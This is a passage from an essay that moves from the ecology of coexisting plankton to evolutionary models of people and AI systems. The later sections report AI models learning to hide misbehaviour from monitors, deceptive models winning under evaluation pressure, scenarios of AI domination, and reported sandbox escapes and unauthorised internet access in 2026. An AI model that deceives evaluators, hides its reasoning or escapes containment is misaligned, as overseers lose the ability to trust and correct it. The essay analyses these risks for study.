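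*Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* (2023) reports six shipboard experiments that looked for the required trade-off in natural seawater. Yang, Chang and colleagues diluted either the protists (single-celled grazers) or both protists and viruses. After 12 hours, they used DNA to estimate how fast each type of bacterium grew without enemies and how much it lost to them. In all six experiments, faster-growing types were less resistant to protists and viruses combined, with correlations of −0.47 or stronger. For resistance to protists alone, the relationship was significant in four. Diluting both enemies reduced the number of bacterial types and made their abundances less even.

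These results fit the theory, but part of the correlation could come from estimation error. The growth and resistance estimates for each type come from the same response to dilution, so an error that raises the growth estimate tends to lower the resistance estimate. Fast growth is also an imperfect measure of competitive ability, as algae A and B show.

Other evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Interactive Effects of Viral and Bacterial Production on Marine Bacterial Diversity* reports that diversity peaked at intermediate viral pressure. According to *Antagonistic Mobile Genetic Elements Can Counteract Each Other’s Effects on Microbial Community*, adding phages to natural communities had little effect in some experiments, and clear cases of viral control are usually short-lived, for example after algal blooms.

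### Poisons between algae

Some algae release substances that harm others. Roy and Chattopadhyay compared three diatoms from the Bay of Bengal in *Toxin-allelopathy among phytoplankton species prevents competitive exclusion*. The ratio of the dominant *Coscinodiscus* to the weaker *Biddulphia* was 25 per cent lower when *Chaetoceros*, which they class as toxic, was above its average abundance. The correlation was −0.515, but it came from a short series with gaps and cannot show that a toxin was responsible.

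In their model, each of the two non-toxic species grows per individual at

r_i − α_i x_i − β_ij x_j − γ_i x_i x₃²

where x_i and x_j are the densities of the two competitors, x₃ is the density of the toxic alga and γ_i is the strength of its poison. The poison term has the same form as α_i x_i, the species' limitation of its own growth, so enough poison always lets the two coexist. This follows from the assumption that the harm to each cell increases with the density of its own species. If the poison killed a fixed fraction of the cells, it would act as an extra death rate and give a rare species no advantage.

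### A species that cannot do without its competitor

Hutchinson's other case of coexistence at equilibrium is dependence, in which a more efficient alga needs a vitamin that a less efficient one makes in excess. He thought it reasonably certain that such mixtures occur in the phytoplankton.

Let B, the better competitor for phosphate, need a vitamin that A makes and releases. For each unit of growth, A releases p units of vitamin and B takes up c units. If W is the vitamin concentration and g(W) is the growth that it allows, then

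dB/dt = B (min[f_B(R), g(W)] − D)

dW/dt = p f_A(R) A − c g(W) B − D W

The second equation applies while the vitamin is what limits B. Let W* be the concentration at which g(W) equals D, and S the phosphate concentration of the inflowing water. Both species persist if

R*_B < R*_A and p (S − R*_A) > W*

The first condition means that B can live on the phosphate that A leaves. The second means that A, growing alone, releases enough vitamin for a few cells of B to multiply. If either fails, A remains alone. If both hold, A settles at the density where phosphate limits it, and B increases until the vitamin limits it. B can't eliminate A, because when A declines, the vitamin runs short, B stops growing, and phosphate rises until A recovers.

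At equilibrium, p A = c B + W*. If W* is very small, B's share of the algae depends almost entirely on the amount of vitamin that A releases and the amount that B needs. If each unit of A releases enough for a quarter of a unit of B, B makes up 20 per cent of the algae, and if it releases enough for four units, B makes up 80 per cent. Being better at taking up phosphate lets B invade but doesn't increase its share. If one unit of A can supply 99 of B, A makes up only 1 per cent of the algae but is still safe from exclusion.

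If a strain of B acquires the ability to make the vitamin itself, with no loss of fitness, it displaces A, as B does when the two compete for phosphate alone. Starting from a billionth of A's numbers, the new strain takes about a year to outnumber A by a billion to one. The old strain of B disappears too, unless the new one releases vitamin.

Making the vitamin may slow growth, however. The next table reduces the new strain's maximum growth rate and leaves its other traits unchanged.

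| Loss of maximum growth rate | Phosphate the new strain needs (µmol/L) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | A disappears |
| 10% | 0.25 | A disappears |
| 20% | 0.33 | A disappears |
| 30% | 0.50 | The new strain fails, and A and the old B persist |

Dependence protects the weaker competitor only while independence is impossible or causes a loss of more than about 27 per cent. This condition also matters for people and AI systems that depend on each other.

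### Vitamins in real algae

Many algae need vitamins. *The Vitamin B1 and B12 Required by the Marine Dinoflagellate Lingulodinium polyedrum* cites a survey in which 54 per cent of the species examined required vitamin B12, 27 per cent B1 and 8 per cent biotin. In *Influence of vitamin B auxotrophy on nitrogen metabolism in eukaryotic phytoplankton*, Bertrand and Allen (2012) report cases at sea in which nitrogen and B vitamins together limited growth, and their interaction affected which species were present.

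Hutchinson's picture of two algae only partly fits vitamin B12. Only bacteria and their relatives make B12, according to Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) in *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, so the producer is often not a competing alga. The team grew B12-producing bacteria with a strain of the green alga *Chlamydomonas* that had recently come to depend on the vitamin. The strain survived but grew more slowly than its independent ancestor, so in this case the dependent alga was not the more efficient one.

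Dependence can still be an advantage if the supply is reliable. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, grew *Escherichia coli* in media that contained amino acids. In almost all populations, strains that could no longer make some of these amino acids evolved in under 2,000 generations, and the researchers concluded that selection had strongly favoured the loss.

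Plankton that depend on B12 can also become independent again. *Development of a Biotechnology Platform for the Fast-Growing Cyanobacterium Synechococcus* describes growing a cyanobacterium that needs B12 on plates without it and selecting the colonies that survived. The best strain had two small mutations near the gene for an enzyme that does the same job without B12. It grew more slowly than its parent at first but reached a similar density within 120 hours. An alga that only needs to switch an existing enzyme back on may therefore escape dependence easily, but this would be much harder for one that has lost the gene.

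### Visitors from the lake bed

Hutchinson also asked whether lake phytoplankton are a community in their own right. Biologists had long thought that phytoplankton evolved from algae living on the bottom near the shore, and by 1961 there was evidence that some species move from the bottom into the plankton every year. Besides Lund's work on *Melosira*, Hutchinson cited Alan Brook, who believed that some supposed planktonic varieties of desmids, a group of green algae, were shore forms that had changed shape without any genetic change.

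Hutchinson wrote that "much of our paradox would disappear" if most species had niches on the bottom and their open-water populations perhaps left no descendants. An inflow of i cells per litre per day keeps a species that declines at rate d at a density of i/d. A species that loses 0.13 of its population per day would need 130 new cells per litre per day to remain at 1,000. Competition would still be excluding it from the open water, and it would be present only because cells kept arriving from elsewhere. This explanation fails for the open ocean, where Hutchinson considered it reasonably certain that the community sustains itself.

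### Two reservoirs in winter

*Co-existence in phytoplankton* tested Hutchinson's solutions in two reservoirs during winter mixing, when disturbance should matter most and differences between species should matter least. Of two flagellates, algae that swim with whip-like threads, one was more common when mixing was deep and nutrients were plentiful, and the other did better in slightly calmer water with less phosphorus. The abundance of every species studied differed significantly from the predictions of neutral theory, which treats species as equal competitors.

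These differences suggest that niches matter even during disturbance. They do not show that the species would coexist at a constant level of mixing, since species that prefer different conditions could also be relying on the storage effect. The study also found that sampling less often or at fewer places made some species with distinct peaks appear to peak together, so some reported coexistence may result from how the samples were taken.

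### Tens of species

Hutchinson doubted that predation and dependence could ever allow "tens of species" to live together, and he saw non-equilibrium as the only explanation for the open ocean. His doubt looks right for vitamins. Only three are commonly required, and species that need the same one compete for it, so at equilibrium these vitamins add at most three species to the number that the nutrients allow.

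Viruses could let far more species coexist, because many viruses attack only one kind of host. If each species controlled by a virus holds 1 µmol of phosphate per litre, a supply of 10 µmol per litre has room for nine such species, plus a tenth limited by phosphate. If each holds only 0.1 µmol per litre, there is room for more than ninety. Viruses are also plentiful. Frémont and colleagues put their density in surface seawater at typically more than ten billion per litre.

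It is less clear whether real viruses are specific enough. In *Impact of Lytic Phages on Phosphorus- vs. Nitrogen-Limited Marine Microbes*, host-specific viruses let two kinds of bacteria coexist in a model where one would otherwise have excluded the other, but all the model's populations persisted in only 36 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen parameter sets. In *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022) found in simulations that a phage infecting both a fast-growing and a slow-growing strain can eliminate the fast-growing one.

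Viruses are also not the main cause of death everywhere. Frémont and colleagues report that viruses infect few *Prochlorococcus* cells in the surface waters of the subtropical North Pacific, where grazers cause most of the deaths. In the Southern Ocean, viruses caused more of the losses among cryptophytes, while grazing mattered more for diatoms, the group in which Hutchinson found his clearest evidence of long coexistence. Grazers that choose their prey by size are less specific than viruses, so they probably add fewer limiting factors.

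## Models of people and AI systems as two interacting populations

The models in the earlier sections describe organisms that multiply, pass on their traits and compete. These models can apply to AI systems only if something in how companies build and run those systems corresponds to each of these processes.

### What would make AI systems a population

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies copy AI systems by deploying them and by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an older one. Training introduces variation. Computing power, money and users' attention are limited, so systems that attract more of them become more common. Like algae, AI systems can undergo selection without wanting to reproduce.

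Inheritance is the weakest part of the parallel. An alga resembles its parent because it copies the parent's genes, but a new AI model resembles the previous one only as closely as its developers choose. Developers could therefore remove a successful trait in one round of training, and nothing comparable happens to diatoms in a lake.

It is also unclear what counts as an individual. Lo and Zhao count a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, as one individual, so a large model counts as several. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts active systems that can help add more systems, for example by using stolen credentials or deploying a freely available model on computers they have acquired. A chatbot that only answers questions counts under the first definition but not the second.

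Other researchers don't treat AI as a population, or do so only under a further assumption. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), the population consists of people, who choose whether to use AI as a complement to their skills, as a substitute for them, or not at all. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) treats people and AI as two species competing for finite resources only if AI agents are driven to survive.

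Competitive exclusion would also require the same resource to limit both people and AI systems. Lo and Zhao's model has no such resource. Its AI lineages compete with one another, and AI activity directly raises or lowers human population growth.

### Shared failures and selective rescue

A lineage in this model is a group of AI instances that share a heritable policy, such as the models of one family. Because they also share weights and infrastructure, one fault can disable all of them at once. Lo and Zhao call such an event a shock, and count power shortages and coordinated shutdowns as shocks too. After a shock, the instances need help to recover, much of it from people.

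Time passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year, so a human generation of 25 to 30 years contains roughly 25 to 120 AI generations. In each cycle, an instance either spends part of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or puts everything into its own replication, which they call self-directed behaviour. The table gives the average number of instances that each behaviour leaves for the next cycle.

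| Behaviour | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) | Shock (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c + sB) | s h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s) h_H + h_A |

- m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance pays for in a normal cycle, and c is the fraction of this that helping people costs.
- s is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore or reward an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
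- h_H is what human restoration adds after a shock, and h_A is what the lineage restores by itself.
- B is the reward that people give in normal cycles, as a fraction of m.

If a share f of the instances is aligned, the lineage's long-run growth per cycle is

I(f) = p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c))]

where r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly people favour aligned instances. The logarithms appear because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. Within a cycle, however, the descendants of aligned and self-directed instances add up, like the cells from patches of water that exist side by side. A lineage can therefore mix the two behaviours to protect itself against a shock.

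If people help all instances equally (s = ½), the best share is zero. Aligned instances may leave people richer and better able to restore AI systems, but every lineage gains equally from this, so the benefit cancels in comparisons between lineages, just as a shared shortage cancels in a comparison of two algae. If targeted rewards at least make up for what is lost by helping (rB ≥ c), the best share is one, with or without shocks.

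Between these cases, shocks decide the matter. Take perfect accuracy, no self-restoration and no rewards. The growth rate is then p ln(f h_H) + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]. Its slope is zero where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c. Allowing for errors and self-restoration, but still without rewards, the best share is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is the loss from human help that reaches self-directed instances, and the third is the loss from the lineage's ability to restore itself. The best share is above zero only if targeting is more accurate than

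s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, equivalently, if self-restoration relative to human restoration is below

h_max = rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

### A lineage that hedges

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, shocks occur in 5 per cent of cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources. An instance has enough resources to create two new ones in a normal cycle (m = 2), h_H is 1, people target perfectly, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The best share is 0.05/0.10, or one half.

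| Aligned share | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor in a shock | Long-run growth per cycle (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.534 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.565 |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.558 |

This result depends on the variation between normal cycles and shocks. Averaged over both, a self-directed instance leaves 1.90 descendants and an aligned one leaves 1.76, so the self-directed lineage would win in a constant environment with these averages. By contrast, the bacteria under alternating dilution ended up as they would have at the average dilution rate.

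The mixture also requires the instances to choose independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If the whole lineage acts together, it does best by being either entirely aligned or entirely self-directed. With the values above and perfect targeting, full alignment is better as long as the lineage can restore itself at less than 16 per cent of the human rate. A lineage that mixes keeps some alignment until that ratio reaches 53 per cent. Coordination therefore brings people more help at low ratios, but the help ends at a lower ratio than it does with mixing.

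### How much help people need

Lo and Zhao write human population growth per human generation as

γ_H + Λ(ν) [f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋]

Here γ_H is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ the harm of self-directed activity. The function Λ is the influence of AI, which rises with ν, the number of AI instances per person. If AI grows much faster than people do, its influence approaches its maximum, Λ_max. Human numbers then keep growing only if the aligned share exceeds

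f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋)

When the influence of AI has no upper limit, γ_H/Λ_max is zero. In that case, f_req is one third if helping does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

The theorem behind this threshold applies if an AI lineage can outgrow people without their help. The lineage's growth per cycle without that help is γ_A = p ln h_A + (1 − p) ln m, and the condition is Mγ_A > γ_H, where M is the number of AI generations per human generation. Because M is so large, a modest γ_A is enough. In the example, a lineage with h_A = 0.1 would grow about 800,000-fold in 25 cycles. When the condition holds, people survive if f* is above f_req and die out if it is below.

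The next table applies the theorem to the same example with f_req at one third, a value that Lo and Zhao also use.

| Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Best aligned share under perfect targeting | Accuracy above which any alignment persists | Accuracy above which people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 77% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 0.36 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 87% | Impossible |
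| 0.40 | 0.12 | 94% | Impossible |
| 0.60 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

In the fourth and fifth rows, helping people still benefits an AI lineage, yet the human population falls to zero. Helpful behaviour in AI systems is therefore poor evidence that they help enough to sustain the human population. If shocks occur in only 2 per cent of cycles, the best share is at most 0.2, and even perfect targeting cannot meet the requirement.

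Lo and Zhao use "coexistence" to mean that both populations grow without limit. Whether people would also recover if they became rare depends on whether AI still needs them.

### How the dependence erodes

Shocks favour helpful behaviour only while AI lineages need people's help to recover. Lo and Zhao describe three ways this incentive can disappear even if shocks stay just as frequent.

A lineage might spend resources on repairing itself. With 95 per cent accuracy and the other values of the example, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields nine units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on self-repair yields slightly less than nine, the lineage does best to spend about 4.5 per cent of its resources on helping people and nothing on self-repair. If it yields slightly more, the lineage does best to spend the same amount on self-repair and nothing on helping people, so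 the aligned share drops abruptly from 45 per cent to zero.

Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without new technology if a fixed human capacity for restoration must serve more and more instances. In one simulation, the AI population starts at a hundredth of the size at which human capacity would provide one unit of restoration per instance. People target restoration with 98 per cent accuracy, and the lineage restores half a unit by itself. If no shock occurs, alignment stops being advantageous after about thirteen cycles. Shocks can bring the population back below the threshold for a while, but a lineage that can grow unaided eventually stays above it.

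People may also stop targeting, because judging which systems have been helpful takes effort while everyone may share the benefits. If the benefits are entirely shared, people who make the effort have fewer descendants than those who don't, and the habit dies out. If those who target gain something extra, the habit can spread, but only from a sufficiently large group. In the example with no self-restoration, alignment would be advantageous only if at least 49 per cent of people targeted perfectly. This part of the model treats targeting as inherited, so it has little bearing on a regulator that taxes everyone to pay for evaluations.

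### When people become rare

People's capacity to restore AI systems after shocks may shrink as human numbers fall. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, this protects people, because each shock then destroys more of the AI population, its harmful influence weakens, and human numbers can recover. The AI population depends on people much as the alga depends on its competitor's vitamin. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot settle at zero under these conditions, but they leave open whether the two populations stabilise or keep fluctuating.

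As in the models of cycling algae, a population may recover in the equations after falling below one individual, though a real one could not. Lo and Zhao's simulations track logarithms of abundance, so no population in them reaches zero.

If AI can sustain itself, the feedback reverses. Fewer people means less human restoration, which makes helping people less worthwhile, so being rare is a disadvantage and people decline faster. Lo and Zhao simulated this case 1,000 times from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of the runs, human growth raised the aligned share above the required level within ten human generations, after which both populations grew indefinitely. One such run had five shocks in the first human generation, while a run that ended in human decline had one. The extra shocks slowed the growth of the AI population and gave people time to build their capacity for restoration.

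Shocks can also preserve people's ability to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that independence from AI puts people at a disadvantage but saves them when AI systems fail. In their model, when failures are rarer, people come to rely on AI more and are less able to restrict it. In one example, failures in 1 per cent of cycles preserve enough independence for people to control AI if a human generation spans at least 13 cycles. If failures occur in 0.2 per cent of cycles, a generation must span at least 64.

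### Penalties and their aftermath

People can also restrict the replication of systems that they judge to be self-directed. If their judgement is imperfect, harsh penalties can favour pretence. Suppose helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, faking help by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Genuine help is then the best policy only if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 per cent of a self-directed instance's offspring. Below that range, self-direction is the best policy. Above it, faking is best, because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake while successful fakers avoid every penalty. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models were penalised for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning and, under strong pressure, learned to hide it.

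When penalties end, alignment declines unless restoration or rewards still favour it. If people don't target at all, helping lowers fitness by 5 per cent per cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the ratio of the fully aligned type to the self-directed type falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value in that time.

### The speed of selection

Adjustment can also be very slow. Lo and Zhao show that the expected time for the best type to overtake another is at least ln(1/z₀) divided by the difference in their growth rates, where z₀ is the best type's initial abundance relative to the other's. In the example, the half-aligned lineage's growth rate is 0.017 per cycle higher than the fully aligned lineage's. If it starts at a thousandth of the other's size, it takes at least 410 cycles on average to overtake it, or between 3 and 17 human generations.

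They also simulated AI populations that had become highly aligned under penalties and rewards, then removed both. After 50 cycles, or one human generation, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 in each of three cases, although the long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come within 0.05 of those values. Observing good behaviour for a single lifetime would therefore reveal little about which of the three long-run values the population was approaching.

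Most of the theorems about both populations assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to its best value, which conflicts with these delays. Lo and Zhao list this assumption as a limitation. Real adjustment could be faster than selection among existing types. The companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes such selection from learned improvements that later models inherit and from searches for improvement that the agents themselves direct.

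The numbers are also uncertain, because no record exists of failures that match the model's definition of a shock, and the limit p/c changes with the length chosen for an AI generation. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 parameter combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-restoration and no rewards. The best aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal cycles raised this to 36 per cent, which suggests that steady rewards for help may do more than rescue after rare disasters. Wider changes to the ranges gave anything up to 99.7 per cent, so none of these figures is a probability of human survival.

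They acknowledge that the model does not derive the effects of AI on people from a theory of production or resource use, and that it leaves out strategic planning by AI systems. It also leaves out the organisations that develop and deploy those systems, which may matter most. A company can retire a fast-growing lineage, or a government can order one shut down, for reasons unrelated to how well it replicates.

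### Mutual benefit as an equilibrium

Other work starts from mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people supply AI systems with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and receive prediction, memory and physical help in return. Institutions would keep the exchange reciprocal and reversible.

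The model describes fixed sets of people and AI agents linked in a network. Its variables are each agent's material security, trust and social legitimacy, plus a measure of how far each AI agent has developed. Collected into a list x, they change according to

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where b is outside support, ν limits runaway growth, and the matrix A combines self-limitation, governance and conflict, minus mutual benefit. With one variable for people and one for AI, each limiting itself at rate q, strengthening the other at rate w and under governance of strength g, the system has a single stable equilibrium if q + g > w. Each side must limit itself, with the help of governance, more than it strengthens the other. When this condition holds, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, and stronger governance makes the condition easier to meet.

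This result depends on the strong assumption that society climbs steadily towards higher values of a "coexistence functional", which adds up safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and subtracts conflict. The equations don't explain why a company or an AI agent would act to raise that total. A system that only climbs cannot cycle or behave chaotically, so the equations also rule out the fluctuations that competing algae can produce under constant conditions.

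Chakraborty then simulated a simpler system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for either side. AI dominated mainly when its development started high. The theorem does not cover these results, since it allows only one end state. Removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.35 by suppressing AI development. The index counts AI development as part of coexistence, so the second result partly reflects how Chakraborty defined coexistence.

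| | Lo and Zhao | Chakraborty |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Numbers of people and AI instances, and inherited behaviour | Security, trust, legitimacy and development of a fixed set of agents |
| Source of helpful behaviour | Selection among AI lineages | Mutual benefit and governance, built into the equations |
| Environment | Random shocks in a fixed proportion of cycles | Constant, apart from single disturbances |
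| Good outcome | Both populations grow without limit | The system returns to a stable equilibrium |
| Main danger | AI stops depending on people | Weak governance or one-sided development |

Chakraborty uses single disturbances to test whether the system returns to its equilibrium. Under moderate governance, it recovered from each one in 4.0 to 7.4 units of time. These tests cannot show whether variability itself helps or harms people, and Chakraborty leaves random shocks to future work.

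*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) questions the comparison with mutualism and suggests that invasive species may be a better analogy. Its reason is that companies explicitly design AI systems to do what people do, whereas mutualists and predators usually live differently from their partners or prey. Under that analogy, people and AI systems would compete for the same resources, and neither model includes such competition.

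### Other models and their environments

Few other formal models include both populations. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply three games from evolutionary theory to people and AI: a contest between aggressive and peaceful strategies, a repeated choice between cooperation and betrayal, and a contest of endurance. They look for equilibria, in which neither side's mix of strategies changes any further, and do not study a varying environment.

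*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), another companion paper, includes a varying environment but only an AI population. In its example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. If the wrong action leaves no copies, a lineage that always pursues the task disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its copies pursue the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Unlike the human population in Lo and Zhao's model, this environment does not change in response to what the AI systems do.

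In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems design their successors, and their usefulness to people is a by-product of reproductive success. A geometric mean across generations determines which lineages succeed, as it does for lineages that face shocks. If reproduction rewards both real usefulness and deception, the systems evolve both. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats testing as a selection pressure. In most of its simulations, deceptive models with high scores took over. Only better evaluators combined with tests that adapted over time prevented this without a large loss of performance. Those tests are also a changing environment, but they change in response to the AI systems instead of at random.

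## The argument that rapid change could protect people from AI

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, raised the possibility that people could coexist with many superintelligent AI systems, as many species of plankton coexist on a few nutrients. The post left open which explanation of the paradox would apply. Hutchinson's explanation, that conditions change before the best competitor can eliminate the others, fits the comparison best because AI changes so quickly. Neither Lo and Zhao's model nor Chakraborty's can test this idea, because neither includes competition between people and AI systems for a resource.

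Most hopes for living with more capable AI systems require that the systems want to help people or need people's help. This one requires neither, which is its attraction. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. People and AI systems need the same limiting resources.
2. Change keeps shifting the advantage from one side to the other.
3. Each shift comes before the losing side has disappeared.
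4. The losing side recovers when its turn comes.

Hutchinson's paper supplies the first three. The fourth is needed because alternating advantages otherwise average out, and it requires something like the storage effect.

### Electricity, land and paid work

AI systems need electricity, land for their data centres and power plants, and paid work, since companies keep them running because somebody pays for what they do. People need all three too, but so far the overlap is much greater for some of these resources than for others.

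A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Powering it with solar panels in a sunny place, at a yearly average of about 100 kilowatts per hectare, would take 10,000 hectares. Wheat on the same land could feed some 160,000 people, though it would supply only about 1.6 kilowatts of food energy per hectare. The world has around 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so it would take 1,500 such data centres to cover 1 per cent of it. Land is therefore a shared resource that does not yet limit people or AI. Electricity is closer to being a limit, because homes and data centres often draw on the same grid.

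People and AI already compete for paid work, at least inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $50,000 in a working month, at the prices that outside customers pay. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. People may not act on such answers, and list prices overstate what OpenAI pays, but the answers show that a research budget can buy either people or machines. OpenAI was also hiring people for safety work, so for now the two also complement each other.

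Some people reply that advanced AI would want different resources than people do. Earth holds only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, and machines need neither oxygen nor food. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, ends with the hope that machines might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. It also points out that bacteria kept many of their old ways of living after animals and plants evolved. But resources on Earth are easier to reach, especially for systems that start here. A lack of competition would not guarantee safety either, since people have wiped out rainforest species by clearing land for purposes unrelated to those species.

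Even if this reply is right, it does not support the argument from change. If AI systems and people had separate limiting resources, they could coexist at equilibrium, and people would not need rapid change to protect them from competitive exclusion.

### A trend, with some turn-taking among the machines

For the advantage to keep shifting, AI systems would have to fall behind people now and then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon at 80 per cent success grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

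In November 2026 METR extended its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, after an earlier plot in which the time horizon doubled every four months.

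A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. It has risen steadily for years, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, from an eleven-week METR investigation at the company, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

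These numbers have many critics, but the critics mostly dispute the steepness of the line or the units on its axis:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.
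- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.
- Naam argues that benchmarks flatter AI. In the companies' own work, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long.

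Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If he is right, people have more time than forecast, though the advantage is still shifting toward AI.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Neither a jump upwards nor a steady climb would be a reversal.

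Progress can also stall in one respect without reversing. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text before any further training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes almost no difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. During the flat years the models became more capable anyway, through later stages of training and the move to models that reason at length. (Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.)

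Some turn-taking does occur among AI models. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led one widely used index at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at 62 points on a more ordinary setting. A new model can even be worse than its predecessor in some respects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, so he kept using Claude Opus 5.5. When one model falls short, the work goes to another model, so the fluctuation may preserve a variety of AI systems without helping the people who compete with them.

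People still have an advantage over AI in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. At OpenAI, agents completed 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs without help, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. This advantage looks more like a separate niche than a temporary lead that passes between competitors. It would protect people while it lasted, but rapid change threatens it.

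### What the pauses of 2026 changed

Setbacks to AI development in 2026 are the best available test of whether the advantage can swing back. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause also covered internal use of the frontier models.

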